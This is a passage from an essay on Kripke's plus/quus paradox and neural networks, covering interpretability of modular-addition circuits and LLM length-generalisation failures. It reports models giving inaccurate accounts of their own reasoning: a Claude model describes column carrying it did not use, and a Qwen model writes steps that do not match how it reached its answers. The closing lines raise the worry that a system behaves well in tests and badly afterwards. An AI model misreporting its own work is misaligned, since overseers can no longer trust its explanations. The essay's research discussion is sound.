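| 20 + 30 | 20 and 30 | 50 | 20 and 30 | 50 |
| 60 + 3 | 60 and 3 | 63 | −60 and 3 | 0 |
| 68 + 57 | 68 and 57 | 125 | −68 and −57 | 0 |

With the minus signs, the network computes a close relative of quus that gives 0 instead of 5. To compute plus, it would have to undo the minus signs, most obviously by outputting ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b). This has four multipliers going into the ReLUs and four coming out, each 1 or −1, so their squares add up to 8. The total for the original network, ReLU(a + b), is 3, so weight decay now favours the relative of quus over plus.

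Few engineers would choose this encoding deliberately, but similar things happen by accident. The same eight bits stand for 200 if a program reads them as an unsigned number and −56 if it reads them as signed. Wilson acknowledges that weight penalties depend on a network's parametrisation, meaning how its weights determine the function.

The complexity measure that Mingard and colleagues used also depends on the order in which they listed the inputs. For example, if the inputs are in numerical order, the function that outputs the first digit of its input produces 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compress well. If the inputs are shuffled, the same function's outputs look random and compress poorly. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on this one. But the networks received the seven digits unscrambled, and a scrambled encoding could make different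 functions easy to learn.

Even with a sensible encoding, the simplest function that fits the examples may not be the intended one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to difficult problems often rely on superficial features that are reliable only in training. Suppose a careless engineer trained a network only on sums that never require a carry. Addition without carrying would fit every example, and it would be simpler because each column could be added separately. A preference for simplicity could then explain why the network gives 28 for 19 + 19, but it would not make 28 the answer the engineer wanted.

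### Symmetry instead of simplicity

*Filter Equivariant Functions* replaces simplicity with a condition on how a function treats longer and shorter lists. Filtering a list means removing every element of some chosen kind, such as every 2. A function on lists is filter-equivariant if filtering before applying it always gives the same result as filtering afterwards. Reversing a list meets this condition. For example, reversing [1, 2, 3] and then removing the 2 gives [3, 1], as does removing the 2 and then reversing the list.

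A quus-like rival of reversal might reverse lists of up to 57 elements and leave longer ones unchanged. If we apply it to the list of numbers from 1 to 58 and then remove the 58, the remaining numbers are still in their original order. If we remove the 58 first, the list has only 57 elements, so the rival reverses it. The results differ, so the rival isn't filter-equivariant.

The paper proves that the outputs of a filter-equivariant function on lists with just two different elements determine its outputs on all longer lists. Suppose f is such a function, and someone wants to know f[3, 2, 1, 2] from these three examples:

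f[2, 1, 2] = [1, 2, 2]

f[3, 2, 2] = [2, 2, 3]

f[3, 1] = [1, 3]

Each input is the longer list with one number removed. Because f is filter-equivariant, each output is the unknown answer with the same number removed. The first number in the answer must therefore come first in every output that contains it. Only 1 does, so the answer starts with 1. Crossing out the 1s leaves [2, 2], [2, 2, 3] and [3]. Now 2 comes first in every list that contains it, and it still does after one 2 is removed from each, so the next two numbers are both 2. Only 3 is left, so the answer is [1, 2, 2, 3]. The function has sorted the list, although no step relied on the assumption that it sorts.

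If a function also ignores which elements the list contains, as reversal does, the single example of it turning [2, 3] into [3, 2] determines its output for every list.

This gives a precise meaning to Lewis's idea of going on in the same way, for at least some functions, without depending on the length of a definition in any language. But the symmetry itself needs justification, and the paper concedes that it "could be subject to skeptical regress". The same finite set of examples fits both a function that is filter-equivariant for all lists and one that is filter-equivariant only for lists of up to 57 elements.

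Many regular functions also lack filter equivariance. One example in the paper repeats the first element once, the second twice and the third three times, so it turns [3, 7, 5] into [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. Removing the 3 moves the other elements forward and changes how often they appear. Column addition lacks the symmetry too, because digits affect their neighbours through carries, although the paper expresses the hope that an extended version of the theory will cover it. An engineer therefore has to know what kind of function she wants before deciding whether to require filter equivariance.

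Addition has a symmetry in that raising either number by 1 raises the answer by 1. This symmetry and 0 + 0 = 0 together determine every sum of whole numbers. Quus violates the symmetry, because 56 quus 56 is 112 but 57 quus 56 is 5, not 113. An engineer can check that network A has this symmetry for all numbers up to 100, but the network's finite input-output map doesn't determine whether the symmetry continues beyond 100. The skeptic can also ask what makes "raise by 1" require 101 after 100 rather than 5.

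## Can looking inside a network show which rule it follows?

An engineer can see that network B, the hand-built quadder, isn't an adder because its weights are simple enough to read. Trained weights are much harder to read, but researchers can sometimes work out what they do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Some of its methods only observe the numbers inside a network, while others change some of them and record the effect on the output.

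Barman and colleagues ask how anyone can know that a model is disposed to add rather than to quadd. If a network would need an extra part to compute quus, looking inside it could answer this evidential question, even for sums that nobody has run. It might also help with the constitutive question of what makes a network follow addition, if the answer is that its internal steps are those of addition.

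### Addition modulo 113

The finitude objection doesn't apply to a finite task. One example is addition modulo 113, where a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 68 + 57, the answer is 12. There are only 12,769 pairs, so a network's input-output map can match the whole function, whereas network A's map matches only a small piece of ordinary addition.

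In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. The network soon fitted the roughly 3,830 training pairs but did badly on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

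The training pairs don't determine the outputs for the other 8,939 pairs, each of which could have any of 113 outputs. More than 10^18,000 functions therefore fit the training data, and all but one of them are quus-like rivals of addition modulo 113. The final network's average loss on the untrained pairs was about 0.00000024, low enough to exclude every rival. If the network had got even one of these pairs wrong, it would have given the right answer a probability of at most 50%, which means a loss of at least 0.69 on that pair. That alone would have raised the average to at least about 0.00008.

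### Adding with dials

Nanda and colleagues also worked out that the network adds by rotation, much as an hour hand that starts at 10 and moves on 3 hours ends at 1. It works as if each number had a place on dials with 113 evenly spaced marks. On one of these dials, each number sits 14 marks further round than the number before it. The number 68 is at mark 48, because 68 × 14 = 952, which leaves a remainder of 48 after division by 113. Similarly, 57 is at mark 7.

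The weights store each place as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where a is the number and w is 14/113 of a full turn. The attention and ReLU units combine the coordinates of the two inputs, a and b, according to two formulas from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

This gives the coordinates of the place where the two turns end, which is mark 55 here because 48 + 7 = 55. The network then calculates the score cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. The score is 1 if c is at that place and lower otherwise. The number 12 is at mark 55, so it scores 1.

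A single dial barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The number 4 is at mark 56, for example, and scores 0.998. But the network has five dials, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks apart, and it adds up their scores. The table gives the scores of three possible answers to 68 + 57, assuming that all five dials count equally (in the real network, their strengths differ somewhat):

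| Possible answer | 14 marks | 35 marks | 41 marks | 42 marks | 52 marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.97 | −0.80 | 0.18 | −0.43 |

The evidence for this description is unusually good. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair, and the five dials account for 95% of their variation. The researchers also removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five dials' frequencies made the loss much higher, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers instead blocked the ten channels that carry the dials' coordinates from the ReLU units to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by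 giving all 113 answers the same probability.

An average such as 95% could still hide a quus-like exception, because one deviant answer among 12,769 pairs would hardly change it. Here the loss on every pair rules out such an exception, but on a task with too many inputs to run, a researcher would need to show that the unexplained part can't change any answer.

### A network with two mechanisms

Nanda and colleagues used the dials to reconstruct how grokking happens. The network memorised its training pairs during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. The dials formed between then and about pass 9,400, while the network's accuracy on pairs it had not trained on stayed low. Weight decay then removed most of what the network had memorised, and its accuracy on the untrained pairs rose sharply.

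Shortly before that rise, the network contained a working mechanism for addition but still gave wrong answers. An engineer might say that it already followed addition and that leftover memories were interfering. This explanation resembles Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, but it has a physical basis that the dispositionalist's "normal conditions" lacked. The researchers could separate the addition mechanism from the memories by frequency. When they calculated the loss using only the dials' frequencies, it began to fall before the network's own loss on untrained pairs did.

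But this separation doesn't show which mechanism was interfering with the other. Someone who wanted a lookup table for the training pairs could say that the dials were interfering with the table. Nanda and colleagues call the last phase of training "cleanup", but that name is natural only if the network is supposed to add.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in architecture could lead to a different algorithm. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and concluded that one with ordinary attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the Clock. They concluded that another, with attention fixed to be equal for every token, used a method they called the Pizza.

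An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. To add 10 and 3, the Pizza uses the midpoint between them, which lies inside the face in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the same direction but further out, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 lies directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs fall on a single line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the line. Treating the two ends of a line alike requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can calculate easily. The Clock requires multiplying coordinates, which attention makes possible.

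The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the face, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite cause similar trouble, and the network makes up for this by using several circles. When the researchers left it with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three. For a single circle, the Pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock's for about 75%.

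Both networks were perfectly accurate, so they had the same input-output map. If following the rule for addition modulo 59 required one particular procedure, at most one of them could be following the rule. More plausibly, both are, just as two children both add when one uses columns and the other uses heaps of marbles. The mechanism can show how a network adds, but no particular mechanism is necessary for adding.

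### One algorithm or several?

Researchers now disagree about whether these networks used different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined Zhong and colleagues' original Clock and Pizza networks and trained hundreds of new ones. They found that in both kinds of network, the inputs to the ReLU units formed the flat disc that comes from adding the two numbers' positions, as the Pizza algorithm does. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

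*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as versions of a more abstract one based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. A prime number such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but each dial still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the table above, for example, 4 is next to 12 on one dial and almost opposite it on another.

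Whether the disc is there is a question of fact. The rest of the dispute is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Similarly, two bread recipes that differ only in the order of kneading can count as one recipe or two, depending on whether that order matters. None of this helps the skeptic, since every proposed description gives 12 for 68 + 57.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric formulas in a network that generates an image of the answer. But by Zhong and colleagues' measure, only about a third of their one-layer transformers stored numbers on circles, and fewer of the deeper ones did.

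Multiplication modulo 113 long seemed to need a messier mechanism than addition, one that used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the wrong choice of analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so a network can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the mechanism looked simple and was the same as the one for addition. Someone who knew only the mechanism might reasonably report that the network adds modulo 112. As with the four-token network, whether it adds or multiplies depends on what its tokens stand for.

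### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition alongside many other tasks. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. After they trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.74% of held-out sums right.

The researchers found that parts of the model raise and lower the scores of possible answers in waves. A slow wave favours all the numbers near the right answer. A fast wave favours numbers at regular intervals. With a period of 10, for example, it favours every number with the right last digit. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, since the answer is 108. To test whether the waves mattered, the researchers filtered them out of the attention layers, out of the blocks of ordinary units between them (called MLPs),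 or out of both:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.12% correct | 35.89% correct | 5.94% correct |
| Fast | 78.36% correct | 98.10% correct | 27.08% correct |

The model's mistakes also fitted the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6.

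Pre-training on ordinary text mattered. The same architecture trained only on sums reached 94.44% accuracy and developed no fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by 1. A smaller model trained only on sums reached 53.95%, but when the researchers gave it the lists of numbers that a pre-trained model uses to represent its tokens, it reached 100% in all five runs. Training on the same sums can therefore produce different mechanisms, depending on how the network represents numbers at the start.

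Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced similar pathways in one of its Claude models in 2025. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying a 1. People also sometimes describe a method they didn't use. Neither the model's description nor the mechanism gives any reason to doubt that the sum was 95. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models reuse base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year, which wrap around from December to January.

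A good estimate and the last digit are enough to give an exact answer. Suppose the correct sum is 95. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. If the estimate is 101, the nearest is 105, which is wrong by exactly 10. Zhou and colleagues found that every mistake GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on their sums was a multiple of 10, and suggest that these models use the same kind of mechanism. This is weak evidence, because forgetting to carry produces the same mistakes, as in Network C, which is always wrong by exactly 10.

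### Does a bundle of heuristics follow addition?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with an even less orderly mechanism, a "bag of heuristics". Many units each respond to some pattern, such as an input in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single unit is reliable, but together they usually favour the right answer. One unit promotes "5", "005" and "05" most strongly, and the paper classifies it partly as a heuristic for results from 4 to 6. The ten tokens it promotes most also include 948 and 891, which that description doesn't explain.

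Relying on memorised facts and shortcuts doesn't by itself show that such a model isn't adding, since people rely on them too, and the column method itself needs 200 memorised entries. But the column method also has a general step that can be repeated to add two numbers of a thousand digits each, at least until the person or machine doing it breaks down. A bundle of heuristics has no such step. GPT-2-XL has single tokens only for numbers up to 520, and the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues found chooses among those tokens, so it doesn't determine how to add thousand-digit numbers.

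A bundle also makes quus harder to rule out. A unit that switches on at 57 would be suspicious in a small, tidy adder, but a language model has many units that respond to ranges of numbers, and most of them help it add correctly. An engineer therefore can't rule out a hidden exception just by looking for threshold detectors. She has to work out what the units do in combination, which may be no easier than running the sums.

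If following the rule for addition means using a procedure that would work for numbers of any length, a bundle of heuristics doesn't follow it. On Boghossian's modest reading, though, addition could still be the standard for its answers, since an untidy mechanism can fall short of that standard just as a tidy one can. For both kinds of mechanism, we still have to explain what makes addition the standard.

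### Several descriptions of one network

Researchers often test a proposed algorithm by swapping values between runs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one part holds the sum of the first two. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 10, 20 and 30. She then repeats the first run with that part's value copied from the second. If she is right, the output will be 30 + 3, or 33, instead of 6. An algorithm that predicts the results of all such swaps is a causal abstraction of the network. Chalmers requires that a machine's parts affect one another as the program specifies, and causal abstraction applies this requirement to networks.

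More than one algorithm can pass this test. A researcher might claim that network A runs the rival program that computes d = x − y and then outputs d + 2y. To test this on 68 and 57, she sets d to 20 and leaves y at 57, which means replacing 68 with 77. If the claim is right, the output should be 20 + 114 = 134, and the network does output 77 + 57 = 134. Every other swap also gives the predicted output. No single unit holds d, but researchers usually allow a quantity to be spread over several units, because trained networks often store quantities that way.

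Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem systematically. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that a single part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the swapping test. These findings may not hold for larger networks, where nobody can list all the candidates.

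Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish explanations that only give the same outputs as a network from those whose intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer, and they argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation of the second kind. This distinction is useful because it separates the Clock from a lookup table with the same outputs. But whether the steps match depends on how someone translates a layer's numbers into the quantities of an algorithm, and both descriptions of network A match it exactly under their own translations.

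A match between a network and an algorithm can also come from the translation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. This result resembles Putnam's claim about rocks. A network's internal state usually carries enough information to recover its input, so a powerful enough translation can do the algorithm's calculations even if the network doesn't. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task that the models couldn't do.

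The natural reply is to restrict the translations, for example by allowing only linear ones. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is to run a computation, argued in 2025 that such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Scientifically, this is a good reply. A codebreaker can turn any text into any message with a long enough key, but if a short key turns a long text into sense, the result is almost certainly the real message. Similarly, five dials that account for most of 1.4 million scores are very unlikely to be something the researchers invented. But allowing only linear translations doesn't give a unique answer, since the translation from x and y to d and y is linear.

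Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, concludes more pessimistically from Wittgenstein that interpretations will never fully explain the rules underlying a network. One of his examples is an image classifier that learned to call snowy landscapes wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. This example seems to support the opposite view, since researchers found out what the classifier was responding to, and they have found out much more about small networks. But they can't find a reason in the classifier why "wolf" should mean wolves and not snow.

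That we can describe how a network adds in several ways doesn't mean it might compute quus. Network A may add x and y, or it may double y and add x − y, but as long as everyone reads its outputs in the usual way, no correct description implies that it outputs 5 for 68 + 57.

### Is an exception a defect?

Knowing a network's mechanism supports claims about inputs that nobody has tested, and it excludes every rival that would need parts the network lacks. Whether it can also show that an output is a mistake is harder to say. Network C gives 28 for 19 + 19, and an engineer might point to the unit responsible and call it a defect. If q stands for that unit's value, which is 1 when both numbers end in 9 and 0 otherwise, the formula for network C simplifies to:

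output = x + y − 10q

This formula fits both an adder that loses a carry and a network that correctly follows a rule with an exception. Copying q from a run on 19 + 18 into a run on 19 + 19 changes the output from 28 to 38, as both descriptions predict. Whether that change is a repair depends on whether someone wants an adder or, like the teacher, a network that drops carries.

The engineer can't show that the exception is a defect just by finding that it has its own unit and that deleting this unit leaves a working adder. Carrying also needs its own units. If she deleted those from an adder for two-digit numbers, the remaining network would correctly add without carrying, but nobody would conclude that carrying is a defect. Some rules do contain exceptions. For example, a calendar program needs extra instructions to leave 29 February out of the year 2100. Removing them would make the program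 simpler, but it would then wrongly include that date.

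## What do networks do beyond their training range, and does the paradox explain it?

Researchers have worked out the full mechanism of only a few small networks. They judge most others by testing them, including on inputs outside the training range, the set of inputs from which the training examples were drawn. For addition, they usually test length generalisation, which is the ability to add numbers longer than any in training. Kripke's speaker answers 125 when she meets a sum larger than all her earlier ones. Networks in the same position often give a wrong answer, and Barman and colleagues argue that Kripke's puzzle should lead us to expect this.

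### One more digit

The researchers fine-tuned several language models on 50,000 random sums each. If the longest numbers in a model's training had n digits, they tested it on 2,000 sums of numbers with up to n digits, 2,000 with n + 1 or n + 2 digits, and 2,000 with n + 3 or n + 4. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results, some of which are in this table:

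| Model | Method | n | Up to n digits | n + 1 or n + 2 | n + 3 or n + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Plain text | 6 | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 small | Column decoder | 6 | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Lucie-7B | Plain text | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | Number features | 30 | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Plain text | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Number features | 20 | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
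| Qwen3-0.6B | Position labels | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Lucie-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, is the clearest case. It added numbers of up to 30 digits almost perfectly, but with 31 or 32 digits it got only about one sum in seven right. Someone who can add 30-digit numbers by columns needs no new skill to add 31-digit ones.

The other three methods give the network some help. The column decoder supplies each number already split into columns and produces the answer from the ones digit upwards. Number features add information about a number's value to its tokens. Position labels mark which column each digit belongs to, but they contain no information about how to carry. All three improved accuracy on longer numbers, but none prevented the decline.

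Barman and colleagues tested whether the networks failed because they encoded the numbers badly. They used probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's internal values. In Llama-3.2-1B, after ordinary fine-tuning, a probe could recover the last digit of the second number 98.1% of the time, but the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Training with number features raised recovery of the sum's last digit to 84.8%, yet this version got only 0.1% of the longest sums right. The researchers cautiously conclude that a better encoding isn't enough for length generalisation, and they don't claim that the encoding problem has been solved.

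### When the rule is in the prompt

They also gave models the rule, as a short procedure for column addition in the prompt. The procedure adds the last digits and the carry, writes down a digit, removes the last digits and repeats. The models had to record the state of the calculation after each step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%.

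Even the correct answers mostly didn't come from the rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. This figure seems to conflict with an appendix, where no execution counted as correct even under more lenient scoring. The model removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carry was right in only 49.4%, about the same as if it had always written the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 as the answer digit at every step. Its final recorded state would have given 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

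This is good evidence that a model can reach a correct answer by a different procedure from the one it writes down, but it isn't evidence that the model was computing something other than addition on those sums. A person can also add without using the method she was told to use.

Another experiment separated finding a rule from applying it. It used 214 word problems, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model had to write a general formula, here (a − b − c) × d, and then use its own formula on a problem with a different story and different numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their formulas. With ordinary numbers, Qwen3-32B correctly applied 181 of its 191 correct formulas. When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, it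 correctly applied only 90. With the large numbers, the model therefore failed mostly at arithmetic rather than at finding the formula.

These were small or openly available models with no calculator or other tools. In the prompting experiments, the researchers also switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning. The results don't measure how well the strongest systems add.

### What stronger models get wrong

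Larger commercial models can add much longer numbers, but the 2025 generation still made mistakes without tools. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. It then usually did the sum with a short program, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

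Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. Sometimes the model lined up the numbers wrongly. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Other times the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10. These two kinds accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

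*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) suggests a reason for the carrying mistakes. Language models write an answer from left to right, although carrying works from right to left. The paper finds that they compensate by looking one column ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 291, a model adds 1 and 2, then adds a carry because the next column, 4 + 9, comes to 13. This gives the correct digit, 4. For 147 + 255, the next column is 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if the ones column does. A model that looks only one column ahead can't determine whether the answer, 402, starts with 3 or 4. If it always left out the carry in such cases, it would compute a quus-like rival of addition.

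The large models' carrying mistakes look less regular than that. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple calculation in which a model has the same probability p of going wrong at each column that adds up to 9 or 10, whatever happened at the others. The chance of getting n such columns right is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a sum with 15 of them, which typically has about 75 digits, comes out right 86% of the time. The calculation fitted several models well, though not perfectly. This pattern resembles a person's occasional slips more than a rule with an exception. But mistakes that look random across many different sums can still recur every time the model is given the same sum.

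How text is split into tokens also affects accuracy. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the short token at the end seems to cause errors.

Extended reasoning makes language models more accurate at addition. In a test that checked the first 15 significant digits, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right with the most reasoning and 76.6% with the least. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.0% right with the most and 82.2% with the least.

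Making a network larger doesn't reliably help it add longer numbers than those it trained on. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit sums and could not add 20-digit numbers. It says that generalising to longer inputs often has little to do with model size or the amount of data. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) says that ordinary transformers also struggle with longer sums in binary notation unless someone adds hints about which digits belong together.

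But some networks do add correctly far beyond their training range. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and LSTM networks, which process text one token at a time, to use an external tool while working through the steps of long addition. After training on five-digit examples, both added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The researchers didn't test longer numbers, so Kripke's skeptic could still claim that the networks compute a function that differs from addition starting at 1,001 digits.

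### Do such mistakes show that a model hasn't grasped addition?

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) go beyond concluding that models add unreliably. They propose three signs that a system has the rule for addition: its accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer, it does as well on B + A as on A + B, and it does equally well if new symbols replace the ten digits.

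The 12 models Yan and colleagues tested scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums but lacked these signs. Several did worse on numbers of four to six digits, then better on numbers of eight to ten. Some smaller models got A + B right and B + A wrong for about a fifth of the pairs. With new symbols, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 98.9% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns in familiar text instead of applying a rule.

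The experiments do show that the models relied heavily on familiar digits. The three tests can distinguish a general procedure from a collection of shortcuts, but they can't distinguish plus from quus, because a perfect quadder would pass all of them. Quus gives the same answer whichever order the numbers are in. When a quadder is graded on addition, its accuracy never rises as the numbers get longer, since it gets every one-digit sum right, some two-digit sums and no three-digit ones. It could also compute quus in any set of symbols.

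Failing tests with new symbols is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has to learn an unfamiliar notation as well as add, and it might fail at the first task. Models trained to reason at length did better. In one comparison, where another model judged whether the digits in each answer had been added correctly, a reasoning model based on Llama scored 45.5% with ordinary digits and 39.6% with new symbols, while an ordinary Llama model of the same size fell from 20.4% to 0.1%. The uneven accuracy at different lengths may partly come from how numbers are split into tokens, as it does with GPT-5. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that research on whether models generalise addition or memorise it has supported both answers.

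*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a child who understands addition doesn't sometimes say that 2 + 2 is 5, so a model that makes such errors is "completely failing to understand addition". This is reasonable for 2 + 2, but not for long sums. A careful adult who drops one carry in a hundred will get many 75-digit sums wrong, but we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't understand addition. The paper is right, though, that a high score can be misleading. A network that gets each column right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will get only about 37% of 1,000-digit sums right.

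### Does the paradox predict the collapse?

Kripke's argument establishes that a finite set of sums fits infinitely many functions, including plus. It doesn't imply that a network will fail on longer numbers, though Barman and colleagues write that a model which has learned only regularities of its training data will do so "as the plus/quus problem predicts". The argument applies equally to the speaker who answers 125 and to the networks that added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

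In their own results, Qwen3-0.6B got none of the longest sums right with plain text but 34.2% right with position labels, although the training numbers had the same maximum length in both cases. The skeptic's argument is also the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The researchers explain it well without that argument. They say the labels give the network an inductive bias, which is a tendency to extend the training examples in some ways rather than others.

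A wrong answer also can't show that there is no fact about which function a network computes. When Lucie-7B gives a wrong total for two 33-digit numbers, we learn that its input-output map differs from addition there, but only by assuming that the network has a definite output for that sum. We also judge that output wrong by the standard of addition, which the researchers supplied.

Success would not have answered Kripke's skeptic either. If Lucie-7B had correctly added every pair of numbers with up to a million digits, an engineer would have had much better reason to trust it with long sums, but the skeptic could still have proposed a function that differs from addition only when a number has more than a million digits.

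Barman and colleagues could reply that their main claim is about justification, which a finite test can't supply by itself. They think abstraction and recursion could supply it. Abstraction replaces particular numbers with variables, as in the formula for the eggs, and recursion applies a procedure repeatedly to its own results. On this reading, the failures on longer numbers are a warning to engineers but don't prove Kripke's conclusion.

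That advice is sound. An engineer who has seen only Lucie-7B's 98.6% is not justified in expecting the same at 33 digits, and she learns more from checking the intermediate steps than from checking the answer. But the advice concerns the evidential question, and Hume's problem of induction already gives her a reason for caution.

As an answer to the skeptic, abstraction and recursion have a weakness that Barman and colleagues find in another proposal. Some theorists suggest that a learner could reach a general rule "in the limit" by holding a hypothesis such as "all the numbers in this sequence are positive" until a counterexample appears. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes the words keep the same meaning as the sequence grows, which is what the skeptic disputes. But a recursive procedure also relies on "remove the last digit" and "repeat" keeping the same meaning. Barman and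 colleagues call their justification of the two abilities pragmatic, arguing that they are worth having because finite experience can't support stable rules without them. This is a good reason to build them into networks, but it doesn't identify a fact that makes plus the rule a network follows.

The paper also considers Kripke's appeal to a community's practice of correction. It points out that a speaker lives with such a practice, whereas a model under test is checked only against a fixed list of past judgements. It adds that we can't learn from the practice what ability produces the correct answers. Both points are fair, and the second is another reason to keep Kripke's question separate from the engineer's.

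### Equal scores, different behaviour

The practical worry in AI safety is that a system may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Much of the research on this is about cases where the training examples fit several rules and nobody knows which one a network has learned.

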